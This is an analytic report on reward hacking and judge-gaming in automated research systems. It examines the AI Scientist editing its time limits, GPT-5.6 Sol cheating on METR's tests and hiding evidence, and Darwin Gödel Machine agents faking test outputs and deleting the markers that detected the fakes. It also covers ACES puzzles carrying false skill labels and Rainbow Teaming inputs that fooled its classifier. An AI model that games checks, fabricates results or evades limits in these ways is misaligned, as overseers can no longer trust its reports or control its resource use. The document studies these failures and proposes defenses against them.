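A search could still game a belief-shift reward in another way, by producing plausible but false claims. The model would believe them at first, the data would contradict them, and each would count as a discovery. In the original experiments, most surprises did involve a hypothesis that the model had believed and the data failed to support. Honest research on mistaken assumptions would produce the same pattern, so someone would have to read the hypotheses to tell whether the search was correcting real misconceptions or inventing claims to refute.

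## The AI Scientist's edited time limits

Some of the AI Scientist's best-known failures involve changes to its experiment code that its creators did not want, and have little to do with its judges. Sakana AI described two of them as "bloopers" when it announced the system on 13 August 2024. Ars Technica mentioned one in the opening paragraph of its report, which the library and publishing standards body NISO reprinted in *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024). Two years later, Dharna and colleagues, two of whom had helped build the system, cited the incidents as a sign that exploiting the surrounding infrastructure may be easier for an automated researcher than doing honest research. Whether that description is fair depends on what the system exploited and what information it had.

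### The three incidents

Each experiment in the 2024 system is a Python file called experiment.py, which the coding assistant Aider edits. Lu and colleagues gave an experiment two hours to run. If it crashed or ran out of time, the system sent the error to Aider, which could change the code and try again up to four times. The researchers wanted Aider to respond to a time-out by making the experiment faster, for instance by training for fewer steps. Sometimes it edited the code to raise the limit instead. Dharna and colleagues reproduce one such edit, which changed the limit from two hours to four.

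In another run, the model behind Aider added a system call to experiment.py that started the script again. Each new copy started another, so the number of running programs grew until a person had to step in.

A third run saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained network, after every update. These files took up nearly a terabyte.

It's hard to tell how common these incidents were. Lu and colleagues report the edited limits "in some cases" but give no count, and they report each of the other two incidents in one run. People who searched the code and logs the team released could not find the experiments shown in Sakana AI's screenshots.

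### Did the model break a rule?

Lu and colleagues describe the edits to the time limit as "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints" and see possible implications for AI safety. In a later account, which Dharna and colleagues quote, the team says the system tried "sneaky ways" to run code for longer. Critics who examined the released code argue that the model changed only the file it had been asked to edit, that no rule forbade the change, and that there was no sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code) to break out of.

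The objection about rules is the easiest to check, because Lu and colleagues printed the prompt for this stage. It contains the idea, the proposed experiment, the baseline results, the number of runs allowed and the command that will start each run, but it doesn't mention time. Chris Lu, the paper's lead author, confirmed the omission to the technology news site The Stack, saying that the model "wasn't aware of the constraints we set on it".

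That can't be quite right for the edited limits, since the system reported time-outs back to Aider. In the published screenshot, the model's output mentions that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds, so by then it had evidence of a limit. But nothing available to it showed that the researchers considered the number a rule rather than another setting in the code. A human assistant in doubt could have asked them, but the AI Scientist ran without anyone to ask.

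The location of the time limit is less clear. In the released version, a separate program starts experiment.py and stops it after two hours, and Aider doesn't edit that program. The screenshot shows the model editing timing code in experiment.py, so the critics infer that an earlier version kept the limit there. However, Lu told The Stack that the model tried "(unsuccessfully)" to extend the time-out. If the number in experiment.py had been the real limit, doubling it should have worked. Perhaps the model changed a number that had no effect on the real limit, or the attempts failed for some other reason. The public evidence shows that the model edited a limit, but not that any experiment was allowed four hours.

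Sakana AI also described the system as modifying "its own execution script", which sounds as if the AI Scientist had rewritten the program that controlled it. The edits the team published were to the experiment, so Ars Technica's phrase, "its own experiment code", was more accurate.

The team's accounts of the sandbox conflict. In 2024, Lu and colleagues wrote that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommended running it in a container with restricted internet access and storage limits. In the 2026 retelling, the team wrote that the experiments ran in a "controlled sandbox", which may refer only to the program that ran and timed them. The earlier description is more credible because it dates from the time of the experiments and fits what happened. A sandbox that capped running programs and disk space would have contained the self-starting script and the checkpoints. The critics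 overstate their case slightly, since the system had minimal sandboxing rather than none. Nobody has shown that the model got past a barrier built to contain it.

### Explanations for the self-starting script

The critics think that the model simply misread its prompt. The researchers wrote in the prompt that after each change "we will run the command", followed by the command that starts experiment.py. They added, in capital letters, that the proposed change must use this command format. They meant that the edited file had to work with their command, but a model could easily have concluded that its edit should include the command. The model's explanation in the screenshot, that the new line would start the next experiment automatically when the current one finished, supports this reading.

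Lu gave The Stack a different explanation, listing the relaunches among several creative ways around the time limit. This is possible too, since relaunching a script might restart a timer inside it. The model's stated reason supports the misreading explanation, though a language model's account of an edit may not reflect what produced it. Saving a checkpoint at every update looks like ordinary waste, since Lu and colleagues mention no storage limit that the model could have been evading.

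The researchers set the limit to control how much computing each idea used. Their concern applies whether or not the model understood this purpose, because a system that edits whatever blocks it will weaken such limits in either case. An obvious fix would also have stayed within the limit.

But the same freedom to edit sometimes helped. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates, and the model fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. The researchers were pleased with this fix but worried when the model tried to remove a time limit. Both the missing folder and the short time limit stopped scripts from finishing, and nothing in the printed prompt distinguishes the two problems. Clearer instructions might have helped, but it is more reliable to enforce the limit in a program that the model can't edit, as the released version does.

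### A clock has no opinion to fool

None of the three incidents meets the conditions for gaming a judge. A clock enforced the time limit, and no model's verdict depended on it. A successful extension could have saved an idea that the system would otherwise have dropped, but only by evading a coded check.

There is also no sign of drift. Each edit to the time limit responded to an error in the current experiment, and nobody has reported that such edits became more common as a run went on. The fault lay in the setup for running code, which gave the model wide freedom to edit and imposed too few hard limits. Even a perfect judge of research quality would not have prevented the edits, the runaway script or the full disk.

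An edited time limit could still contribute to gaming. If the AI Scientist trained its own method for four hours and compared it with a baseline trained for two, the method would probably look better than it was. Lu and colleagues found it difficult to make the system run fair comparisons that control for running time, and they say this often led to misleading conclusions. The reviewer reads only the paper, so it would miss the problem unless the paper reported both times. It might then give a high score to an idea whose only advantage was two extra hours of training.

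This would count as gaming only if the scores also guided the search, and nobody has reported a run in which they did. Review scores were not a criterion even when people chose which papers to submit to the workshop. Lu and colleagues write in the 2026 *Nature* paper that they considered whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the manuscript was properly formatted.

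A direct test would run the AI Scientist in a loop, with the papers it keeps serving as examples for the next batch. One version would keep the papers with the highest review scores, and the other would keep the same number at random. A separate program would record every attempt to change a time limit. If both versions started with such attempts in 5% of experiments, and the share rose to 30% only in the version that used review scores, the scores would be the likely cause. Lu and colleagues put the cost of the 2024 system at about $15 per paper, so ten batches of fifty papers in each version would cost about $15,000.

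The researchers would then have to repeat the winning experiments with equal time for the new method and the baseline. If the new method's advantage disappeared, the reviewer had been rewarding extra time as though it were a better idea, and the search had gamed the reviewer. If the advantage remained, the reviewer had picked out better research and had not been gamed, although the system had still broken a limit.

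### Newer agents and coded scorers

The models in the 2024 incidents may not have recognized the time limit as a rule. Newer agents have exploited tests in ways that are harder to explain as confusion. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test included over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

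METR counts a model as cheating when it scores better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

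The time horizon therefore depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The interval then extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

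METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It did conclude from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes the highest figure hard to believe. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

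Hidden tests and stored answers are coded checks, so this was not gaming a judge of interestingness either. METR was also measuring a finished model, not using the scores to select or train one. The cheating may have come from how OpenAI trained the model, but the evaluation can't establish that, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats.

Coded checks can also fail in a system that selects by score. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs to solve mathematical problems and keeps the ones that score well. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search found where the correct answer used for scoring was stored in memory and altered it to make it easier to achieve. A score drove this search, as in the first condition for gaming, but it came from running a program rather than from a language-model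 judge. An open-ended search that replaced its language-model judge with hidden tests could still fill its archive with solutions that don't work.

The evidence of deception is also stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the AI Scientist. METR reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehavior, and that in incidents OpenAI shared, it tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported this behavior, since more serious problems would probably have been noticed too. METR would be more worried if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

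## Faked tool outputs in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The AI Scientist edited the code of its experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which several of the same researchers helped build, lets coding agents rewrite their own code (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025). Its name comes from Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this in practice for a coding agent, so the DGM makes the change first and then tests the result.

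Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote out the results of tests they had never run. When the researchers rewarded agents for not doing this, one agent earned a perfect score by disabling the detector for fake results. Sakana AI's public summary of the work, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes both as the system hacking its reward function, but only disabling the detector is known to have raised a score.

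### How the agents rewrite themselves

Each agent consists of a language model and some Python code that supplies its prompts, its tools and the order in which it works. The model never changes, so the DGM can improve only the code. It starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files, and then repeats a cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
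2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts programming tasks from a benchmark, and the benchmark's own tests check its solutions.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score.

A low score doesn't keep an agent out of the archive, but it makes the agent less likely to become a parent. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its working children, its weight in the draw is

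w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

A childless agent that solves half of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the first agent has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, and other agents are more likely to be chosen.

Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in Python projects. A version without an archive, which always built on the latest working agent, reached only 23%. One full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

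### Which parts depend on a model's opinion

Tests determine the scores, so the DGM is mostly not a judged search. The main exception is that o1 proposes what to try next. A proposal that looked good but was useless would waste an iteration, though it couldn't raise the new agent's score. Some of the evolved agents also use a language model to pick the best of several solutions. If that model chooses badly, the solution fails the benchmark's tests and the agent scores lower.

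Tests can be gamed too. Zhang and colleagues included the benchmark's private tests in o1's prompt, so o1 could have proposed changes that built the answers into an agent's code. The researchers read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on a different benchmark, Polyglot, where the starting agent scored 14.2%, so much of its improvement must have been general. The evidence is weaker for the best agent from a separate run on Polyglot. When the researchers replaced its model with either of two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point.

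### Tests that never ran

A language model can't run a command by itself. It writes a request in a set format, and the agent's code runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, which the model reads before its next step. When the conversation became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to skip the request and write both the command and a made-up output as ordinary text.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Claude wrote a command to test Django's connection to a database but did not run it. Instead, it wrote fake output that listed six tests, each marked "ok", and a total running time of 0.001 seconds. It then explained what each test verified, said the short time was expected because the tests only imitated the database program, and declared the problem fixed. Sakana AI shows a similar example.

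The invented output stays in the conversation, and at the next step the model cannot reliably tell it from a real result. Sakana AI reports that an agent later proceeded as though its changes had passed all the tests. A false pass gives the agent a reason to submit broken code instead of trying again, as it might have after a real failure message.

This would tend to lower an agent's score, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the submitted code, whatever the agent's log contains. The fabrication therefore earned no direct reward, and neither account reports that it became more common from one generation of agents to the next. The paper's term, hallucination, fits this evidence better than Sakana AI's term, reward hacking. Claude's original training may have rewarded confident reports of success, but the DGM experiments can't show whether it did.

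The search could still have made fabrication more common by accident, as a side effect of a useful feature. Some evolved agents consider their earlier attempts when making new ones. This can lengthen the conversation, and Claude tended to invent results in long conversations.

### An experiment to stop the fabrication

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the DGM could stop its agents from faking tool use. They kept the same search but replaced the benchmark score with a score for avoiding this. The agent's code now added special markers to its record whenever it really used a tool, and a checking program searched the model's text for these markers. Only the code should have produced them, so a marker in the model's text meant that the model had imitated a tool record.

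Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each:

- The first point depended on whether the checker found any faked tool use.
- The second was available only if there was none, and required the model to use tools in all its calls. This presumably stopped agents from avoiding fabrication by avoiding tools.

The final score was the average over the three tasks. An agent that scored 2, 2 and 1 would average 1.67, so falling short on one task was enough to miss a perfect score.

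Zhang and colleagues considered three tasks enough, because an agent that invents results on one task will probably do so on others. But an agent with an independent one-in-five chance of inventing results on each task would go undetected on all three about half the time. A high score was therefore only rough evidence that an agent had stopped inventing results.

The researchers describe one run of 150 iterations. It can show that a particular failure is possible, but not how often to expect it.

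### A partial fix and a perfect score

The agent called node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67. Its ancestors first improved how they logged tool calls, which made invented ones easier to detect. Later changes included several attempted remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the model's text if the tool had not run. Zhang and colleagues count this as a partial solution that did not involve hacking.

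That remedy needs some care, because it also deletes what the checker looks for. It does keep the false result from misleading the model at later steps. But the model may invent results as often as before, and the agent still needs to run the missing test. The score can't distinguish an agent that stops inventing results from one that invents them and then deletes them.

Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second removed the code that logged the markers, although the researchers had told the agents not to change the markers. With no markers in the log, the checker no longer detected faked tool use, but the change didn't fix the faking itself. The paper doesn't explain how node 114 also earned full marks for using tools.

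Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, or optimizing the measured score without solving the underlying problem. They present a single example of it and compare it to reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Sakana AI writes that the system removed the markers "in some cases" and provided real solutions "in many instances", but gives no numbers for either.

It is unclear whether node 114's parent removed the markers to raise the score. The new code still recorded each tool call, in a different format, and its comments describe the change as a switch to "structured format instead of text markers". A programmer tidying the code could have made the same edit. The perfect score would have been the same whatever the reason for the edit. Still, the edit is harder to excuse than the AI Scientist's edits to its time limit, because an explicit instruction forbade this one.

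### A coded detector, not a judge

Node 114 evaded detection by a program that searched for particular markers, rather than by a language-model judge. The case is otherwise close to gaming a judge, because the score influenced which agents became parents, and removing the markers raised the score without reducing fabrication.

The evidence that the search drifted towards such hacks is weaker. One agent with a perfect score doesn't establish a trend, and the paper doesn't report whether node 114 had any descendants. In the main experiments, an agent with a perfect score could not become a parent. If the same rule applied here, the hack could not have spread from node 114, but anyone who picked the highest-scoring agent at the end would still have picked it.

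### Hiding the checker

In this run, the researchers hid the checking functions from the agents while the agents modified their own code. They report that objective hacking happened more often when the functions were visible, but give no counts. The difference is plausible, because an agent that can read the functions can look for a change that satisfies them instead of finding one by luck.

Node 114 shows that hiding the checker isn't enough. The markers were in the agent's own code, and the instruction to leave them alone hinted that they mattered. Scores also give information about a hidden checker, so a search that tries 150 changes and favors those that score well can find a weakness even if the agent never reads the checker's code.

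A language-model judge would probably be even harder to hide. Researchers can hide the judge's prompt, but a generator trained on similar text may already have similar preferences, or the generator's prompt may contain similar criteria, as in OMNI-EPIC.

### If a model judged the agents' reports

Suppose a language model chose which agents became parents by reading their logs, with no tests as a check. It might well accept the Django log, since the names, results and running time all look like real output. A more capable judge might flag the 0.001 seconds, but Claude had already supplied a plausible explanation, and careful reading can't establish whether a command ran.

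Such a judge would make mistakes from the first generation, because Claude invented test results before anyone rewarded it for doing so. Selection could then turn these mistakes into gaming, because agents that invented successful test results would become parents more often than their real performance justified. The DGM avoided this by relying on real tests.

A judge that reads an agent's reports also needs some evidence that the agent didn't write. The o1 step partly met this need, because Zhang and colleagues gave o1 the results of the benchmark's real tests along with the agent's log. This let o1 compare an invented pass with an actual failure. The AI Scientist's reviewer had no such evidence.

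Node 114 shows that the agent must also be unable to change this evidence. The markers came from code that the agents could rewrite, so they could change part of their own evaluation. The checker also treated a lack of markers in the model's text as a good sign. A safer design would use a program outside the agent to record every tool call, and would count any claimed output without a matching record as invented. A missing record would then lower the agent's score.

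A model judge that only looked for contradictions could have a similar weakness. An agent could improve its rating by reporting less, since a shorter report contains fewer claims that could conflict. Asking the judge to reward only claims with independent evidence would remove that advantage, though the judge could still misread the evidence.

### Later versions

The DGM's direct successor, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lets agents rewrite more of themselves, including the procedure that proposes improvements. Partly to prevent gaming of the evaluation, the system doesn't let agents edit the evaluator, the task data or, in the main experiments, how parents are chosen. But agents can still edit their own logging, so a detector that relied on markers in an agent's log would be as vulnerable as before.

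The paper's main safety discussion mentions neither invented tool outputs nor removed markers. This omission is weak evidence that the problem has gone away, since the researchers don't describe a test for it. They warn that using test tasks the agents never see doesn't eliminate gaming of the scores used during the search.

A different failure occurred in an experiment where agents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted papers. One version accepted 99% of the papers and was right only 49% of the time. The system had added its own check for lopsided predictions, and after a correction its accuracy rose to 63%. Comparing the predictions with human decisions exposed the error. If the only measure had been how favorable the reviews were, accepting nearly everything would have looked like success.

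Other self-improving systems also test changes in ways the agent can't see. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the AIDE² system modifies itself and keeps each change only after a hidden evaluation. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes reward hacking as a central failure of such systems and analyzes thousands of attempts by agents to optimize code. It compares an easily computed score that agents can see with performance on real tasks that the researchers held back. This comparison could provide the kind of numbers that the DGM experiment lacks, although the tasks are different and don't specifically involve faked tool outputs.

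Self-improving programs relied on human inspection long before language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. The DGM's researchers likewise caught node 114 by reading its code changes, which the archive had preserved. Reading code changes is feasible for 150 agents but would be much harder for thousands.

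## False labels that misled model judges in diversity search

Node 114 got past a program that looked for markers. In ACES, a system that invents programming puzzles, generated text misled a language model into mislabeling puzzles, which the search then reused as examples. This is the clearest documented case of a search gaming a model judge, although the judge labels the programming skills a puzzle needs rather than rating how interesting it is. The search treats an unfamiliar combination of skills as new.

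### How ACES sorts its puzzles

Pourcel and colleagues built ACES (Autotelic CodE Search) to produce puzzles that are varied as well as hard. Each puzzle is a short test program, and the solver must write a second program whose output passes the test. In one example, the output must be a string that contains the letter "o" 1,000 times but never twice in a row. The solution repeats "ho" 1,000 times.

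The archive is a grid in the style of MAP-Elites, with a cell for each combination of skills. The 2024 version has 20 skill tags, such as recursion and hashing, and 21,700 cells, which matches the number of ways to choose at most five of the tags. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a target cell at random.
2. It finds the three nearest cells that already contain puzzles and takes one puzzle from each, favoring hard ones.
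3. A language model, the generator, reads these examples and writes five new puzzles that should need the target skills.
4. The system discards any puzzle that a language model can't solve in 50 attempts.
5. Another prompted model, the labeler, decides which skills each remaining puzzle needs, and the puzzle goes into the cell for those skills.

The target in the first step does not determine where a puzzle ends up. If the generator was asked for recursion and wrote something else, the labeler is supposed to detect the mismatch.

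### The path of one false label

In preliminary experiments, the generator sometimes wrote a simple, generic puzzle and listed the requested skills in its description anyway. The labeler relied on the description and assigned those skills to the puzzle. Pourcel and colleagues call this label hacking.

Suppose the target is a puzzle that needs recursion, geometry and hashing. The generator writes a test that accepts any five-letter word beginning with "b", such as "bread", but adds a description saying that the solver must search possible words recursively, arrange the letters on a grid and use hashing to avoid repeats. The labeler reads the description and assigns all three tags.

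With a correct label, this puzzle might have joined 200 others in the string-manipulation cell. Each puzzle there would have had, on average, about a 1-in-200 chance of being picked when the system drew an example from that cell. With the false label, it is alone in its cell, so the system picks it on every draw from there. If the system drew from the two cells equally often, the false label would make the puzzle about 200 times as likely to serve as an example. The advantage could be larger, because a lone puzzle in a sparse part of the grid is the nearest example for many of the empty cells around it. The preference for hard puzzles doesn't prevent this, since it only applies among puzzles in the same cell.

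The "bread" puzzle is then included in the generator's prompt as an example to follow. In an earlier version of ACES, the prompt also listed the skills that each example supposedly needed, so it repeated the puzzle's false label. A generator that imitates this example is likely to write another trivial test with another impressive list of skills, and the labeler may assign it to another rare combination.

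This case meets all three conditions for gaming. The labeler's verdict determines which cell a puzzle enters, and so how often the system reuses it. Listing skills in the description changes the verdict without changing the skills needed to solve the puzzle. The verdicts also moved the search towards such descriptions. Pourcel and colleagues report that the oversampling led to "the propagation of misleading descriptions".

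The evidence for the third condition is the thinnest, because the paper gives no counts and describes no control run. A model asked for a recursion puzzle may well mention recursion even if no judge will read the description, so some false claims would have appeared anyway. A control that put each puzzle in a random cell would show how much the labels added. Still, ACES is designed to reuse puzzles from rare cells, so it very likely amplified false labels once it had them.

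The system's own measure of variety would have hidden the problem, since it counts every filled cell, whether or not the label is right.

### Two accounts of the incident

Dharna and colleagues retell the story two years later with details that differ from the paper's.

| | Pourcel and colleagues | Dharna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Preliminary experiments | An ablation study that started from only three puzzles |
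| Number of skills | 20 in the 2024 system | 10 |
| Where the false claim appeared | The puzzle's description | A comment at the top of the code |
| What the labeler read after the fix | The puzzle, a solution and a separately written description | Only the solution code |

The earlier version of the paper lists ten skills, including the bit manipulation and dynamic programming that Dharna and colleagues mention, so their number probably comes from that stage of the project. In that version, a puzzle's description was also a comment inside the test program, so "description" and "code comment" are likely two names for the same text.

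The archive of three puzzles remains unconfirmed. The paper doesn't mention it, and its main experiments start from 155 puzzles taken from an existing dataset. But Dharna and colleagues list the anecdote among those with newly collected details, so they may be describing a run that the paper left out. The number may also be a mistake in the retelling, since every ACES prompt shows the generator three example puzzles. The incident would be less surprising with an archive of three, because one mislabeled puzzle would immediately be among the examples for most new ones, whereas in an archive of 155 it would need the advantage of being in a rare cell to spread.

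The paper is the better source for the fix because it documents the system that its authors went on to use. The two accounts agree on the main point, that the generator's text contained false claims about skills, the labeler accepted them, and the archive looked more varied than it was. Neither account gives the number of puzzles affected, but Dharna and colleagues say that most of the cells filled up.

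They also write that the generator "learned to hallucinate diversity" and was lying. ACES never trains the generator, so it can learn only from the examples in its prompt, and neither account gives evidence that it intended to deceive.

The earlier version also reports labels that seem wrong. To check the labeler, the researchers labeled 60 puzzles by hand, half drawn at random and half chosen to cover rare skills. While preparing this sample, they noticed that the labeler had tagged some puzzles with all ten skills, although its prompt told it to leave out unnecessary ones. On inspection, none of these puzzles seemed to truly combine all ten. The researchers excluded them from the second half of the sample, because a rule that favors rare skills would have picked them too often. Label hacking exploits the same weakness in the search itself. The paper doesn't say whether misleading descriptions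 caused these labels, but excluding the puzzles probably made the labeler look somewhat more accurate than it was.

### Separating the puzzle from its description

Pourcel and colleagues responded by no longer having the generator describe its own puzzles. After a puzzle passes the solving test, a model reads it and one of its solutions and writes a short explanation, without reference to the skills the generator was asked for. The labeler reads this explanation along with the code. For the "bread" puzzle, the model would presumably write that the solver must supply a five-letter word beginning with "b", and the labeler would have little reason to mention geometry.

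This is a good repair because it removes the cause, which was that a false claim could pass directly from the request to the label. The paper says that the repair "mitigates" label hacking, which is suitably modest because the paper reports no rates from before and after the change.

False claims in the code can still reach the labeler. A comment or a function name such as "recursive_grid_search" could mislead the model that writes the explanation, and then the labeler. Showing the labeler only the solution, as Dharna and colleagues describe, would remove the claims in the test program, but the labeler would then have to guess what the test requires.

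A puzzle's code can also use a skill that the solver doesn't need. One puzzle printed in the earlier version has a test program that sorts a list of numbers, and its solution returns five unsorted numbers. The labeler tagged it as a sorting puzzle. This was defensible because the prompt asked which skills were necessary to understand and solve the puzzle, but solving it requires no sorting. An honest, independent description of the puzzle would also mention sorting.

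Puzzles of this kind became common in the earlier experiments, as the work moved from the solutions into the tests. This also happened with methods that didn't use the skill labels, so the labels can't have been the main cause, even though the shift looks like gaming. The researchers suspect the cause was the comments in the original example puzzles, which were in the test program but described what the solution did.

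The repair is also hard to apply when the item being judged is only a description. OMNI-EPIC's second judge could read a fresh account of each generated program, written by a model that had not seen the original task description. But a research idea in the AI Scientist is only text until someone runs the experiment, so a neutral rewrite would remove the promotional language and leave any false statement of fact in place.

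*EliteReplay* (2026), a more recent system, is also open to false claims, but they would do less harm there. It collects varied solutions to training questions for a language model. A labeler proposes approaches that could work on a question, the system prioritizes those not yet in the archive, and the model writes a solution using the requested approach. Only solutions that pass a verifier enter the archive. If a solution were described as using an approach it hadn't used, and the system accepted that description, the archive would be less varied than it appeared, but every answer in it would still have passed the verifier. In ACES, by contrast, the solving test shows that a puzzle has a solution, and a trivial puzzle passes easily.

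### A classifier misled in Rainbow Teaming

Rainbow Teaming automates part of red teaming, the practice of probing a system for weaknesses, by searching for inputs that make a language model respond unsafely. Like ACES, it keeps a MAP-Elites archive. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on Rainbow Teaming, told Dharna and colleagues how its evaluator failed.

The first version used a classifier that read the target model's response and estimated the probability that the response was unsafe. The search kept whichever input scored highest in its cell. It found some inputs that worked, but also inputs so unlike ordinary text that the classifier labeled safe responses unsafe. The search favored these inputs, and the archive filled up with attacks that didn't work.

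This also meets the three conditions, though the classifier judged whether a response was safe, not whether anything was interesting. The search used the classifier's probabilities for selection, and the strangeness of the text raised them without making the response less safe. Samvelyan says the resulting errors led the search to prioritize the misleading inputs, but he gives no figures.

Unlike the false descriptions in ACES, which were plain-English claims that anyone could check against the code, the inputs in Rainbow Teaming made no claim. They misled the classifier because they were outside the range of text on which it was reliable. Reading the inputs might therefore not have revealed the problem, but reading the target model's harmless responses would have.

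### Comparing pairs

The team replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compares two candidates and picks the better one. Samvelyan says this judge was harder to game in the same way. He doesn't say whether the same model made both kinds of judgment, so some of the improvement may have come from a different model.

Comparison itself may have helped, for two reasons. When a search ranks inputs by a classifier's probability, any small increase is enough for one input to replace another. An input rated 0.93 replaces one rated 0.90, then one rated 0.95 replaces that, and the search can move steadily towards the classifier's errors. Storing the scores also lets mistakes persist. An ineffective input that once receives 0.99 keeps its place until something scores higher, which an input that really works may never do.

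When a judge compares inputs, the current occupant of a cell has to win every comparison to stay there. If the judge wrongly prefers an ineffective input to a working one 20% of the time, and its errors are independent, the ineffective input would survive five comparisons with working inputs only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵ = 0.00032).

However, comparison protects better against lucky scores than against a steady bias, because errors caused by a feature of the text aren't independent. A judge that prefers long or strange inputs will tend to prefer them in every comparison, so the ineffective input could survive all five. In Motif, Llama 2 favored longer messages even though it only compared messages in pairs.

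*QD-Rec* (2026), which applies quality-diversity search to recommendations, compares entries more carefully. A language model first reads a new entry alongside its nearest neighbors in the archive and decides whether it is novel. If it isn't, a judge compares it with its nearest neighbor. The system shuffles the two entries, withholds their scores and doesn't tell the judge which one is new, so the judge can't favor an entry for being new or be swayed by an earlier score.

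But if the judge's first verdict is that an entry is novel, the entry goes into the archive without any comparison. This saves a call to the judge, and it makes sense if the verdict is right, since a new kind of item deserves a place even if it is not yet very good. It also means that a weak entry has more to gain from looking novel than from looking good. In ACES, too, a puzzle in an empty cell didn't have to beat another puzzle. *QD-Rec* doesn't report this kind of gaming, but one would expect it to start with the novelty verdict.

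### Suspected gaming in a search for stories

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) relies on model opinion more than ACES does. Language models write the texts, rate their quality and assign each one to a cell. In the main experiments, the system wrote opinions about eating vegetables and short stories about a spy and a politician. It sorted the opinions from negative to positive, and the stories from romance to horror or from a tragic ending to a happy one.

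To rate a text, the system asks a model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is a high-quality story on the topic, and calculates a score from the probabilities of the two answers. It then adds up the best scores from all the cells. The full search reached a significantly higher total than every alternative in 2,000 rounds.

Bradley and colleagues also asked people to rate the texts and sort them into categories. The raters were co-authors and colleagues who didn't know which method had produced each text. The human total in the table combines their judgments of quality and variety. The last two columns show how often the raters agreed on a category with the model and with each other.

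| Method | Human total | Quality rating | Agreement with the model | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no search | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% | 87% |
| Same prompt with its examples shuffled | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% | 67% |
| Reusing all earlier texts, without selection | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% | 60% |
| Selecting for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% | 73% |
| Selecting for quality and variety | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% | 80% |

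The full search easily beat the fixed prompt on the model's scores, but the two were almost level on the human total, and people slightly preferred the individual texts from the fixed prompt. These results are consistent with the search having partly learned to produce texts that its judge overrates. They are not enough to show this, because the full search also had to fill unusual cells, where good texts may be harder to write.

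The third and fourth rows give a more informative comparison. Both methods reuse earlier texts as examples, but only one keeps the texts that the model rates highest. If this selection had mainly taught the system to exploit the model, people should have liked the selected texts less, but they liked them slightly more (3.53 compared with 3.30). This is modest evidence that the model's ratings roughly agreed with people's preferences, because the study was small and the methods also differed in how many texts they kept.

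The researchers suspect reward hacking at the very top of the scale. The model's ratings mostly tracked human ones, but the correlation fell for texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. They suggest that the generator may have produced phrasings that the model rates highly and people don't. The correlation could also have fallen without reward hacking, because almost any measure stops being informative over so narrow a range. To test this, one could ask people to rate texts that scored above 0.995 from both the search and the fixed prompt. If the search had exploited the model, its texts would get lower human ratings than the fixed prompt's texts with the same model score.

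The paper also reports that other pre-trained models, used as stand-ins to score text, were more prone to reward hacking than a prompted language model. That fits Rainbow Teaming's trouble with its classifier, although the two systems judged very different things.

People agreed with the model's category labels about as often as they agreed with each other, with no sign of the false labels seen in ACES. One likely reason is that the generator was never told which cell to fill. It was given example texts and told to write another, so it had no list of requirements to repeat. Readers can also see a story's genre by reading it, but they have to work through a puzzle to find out which skills it needs.

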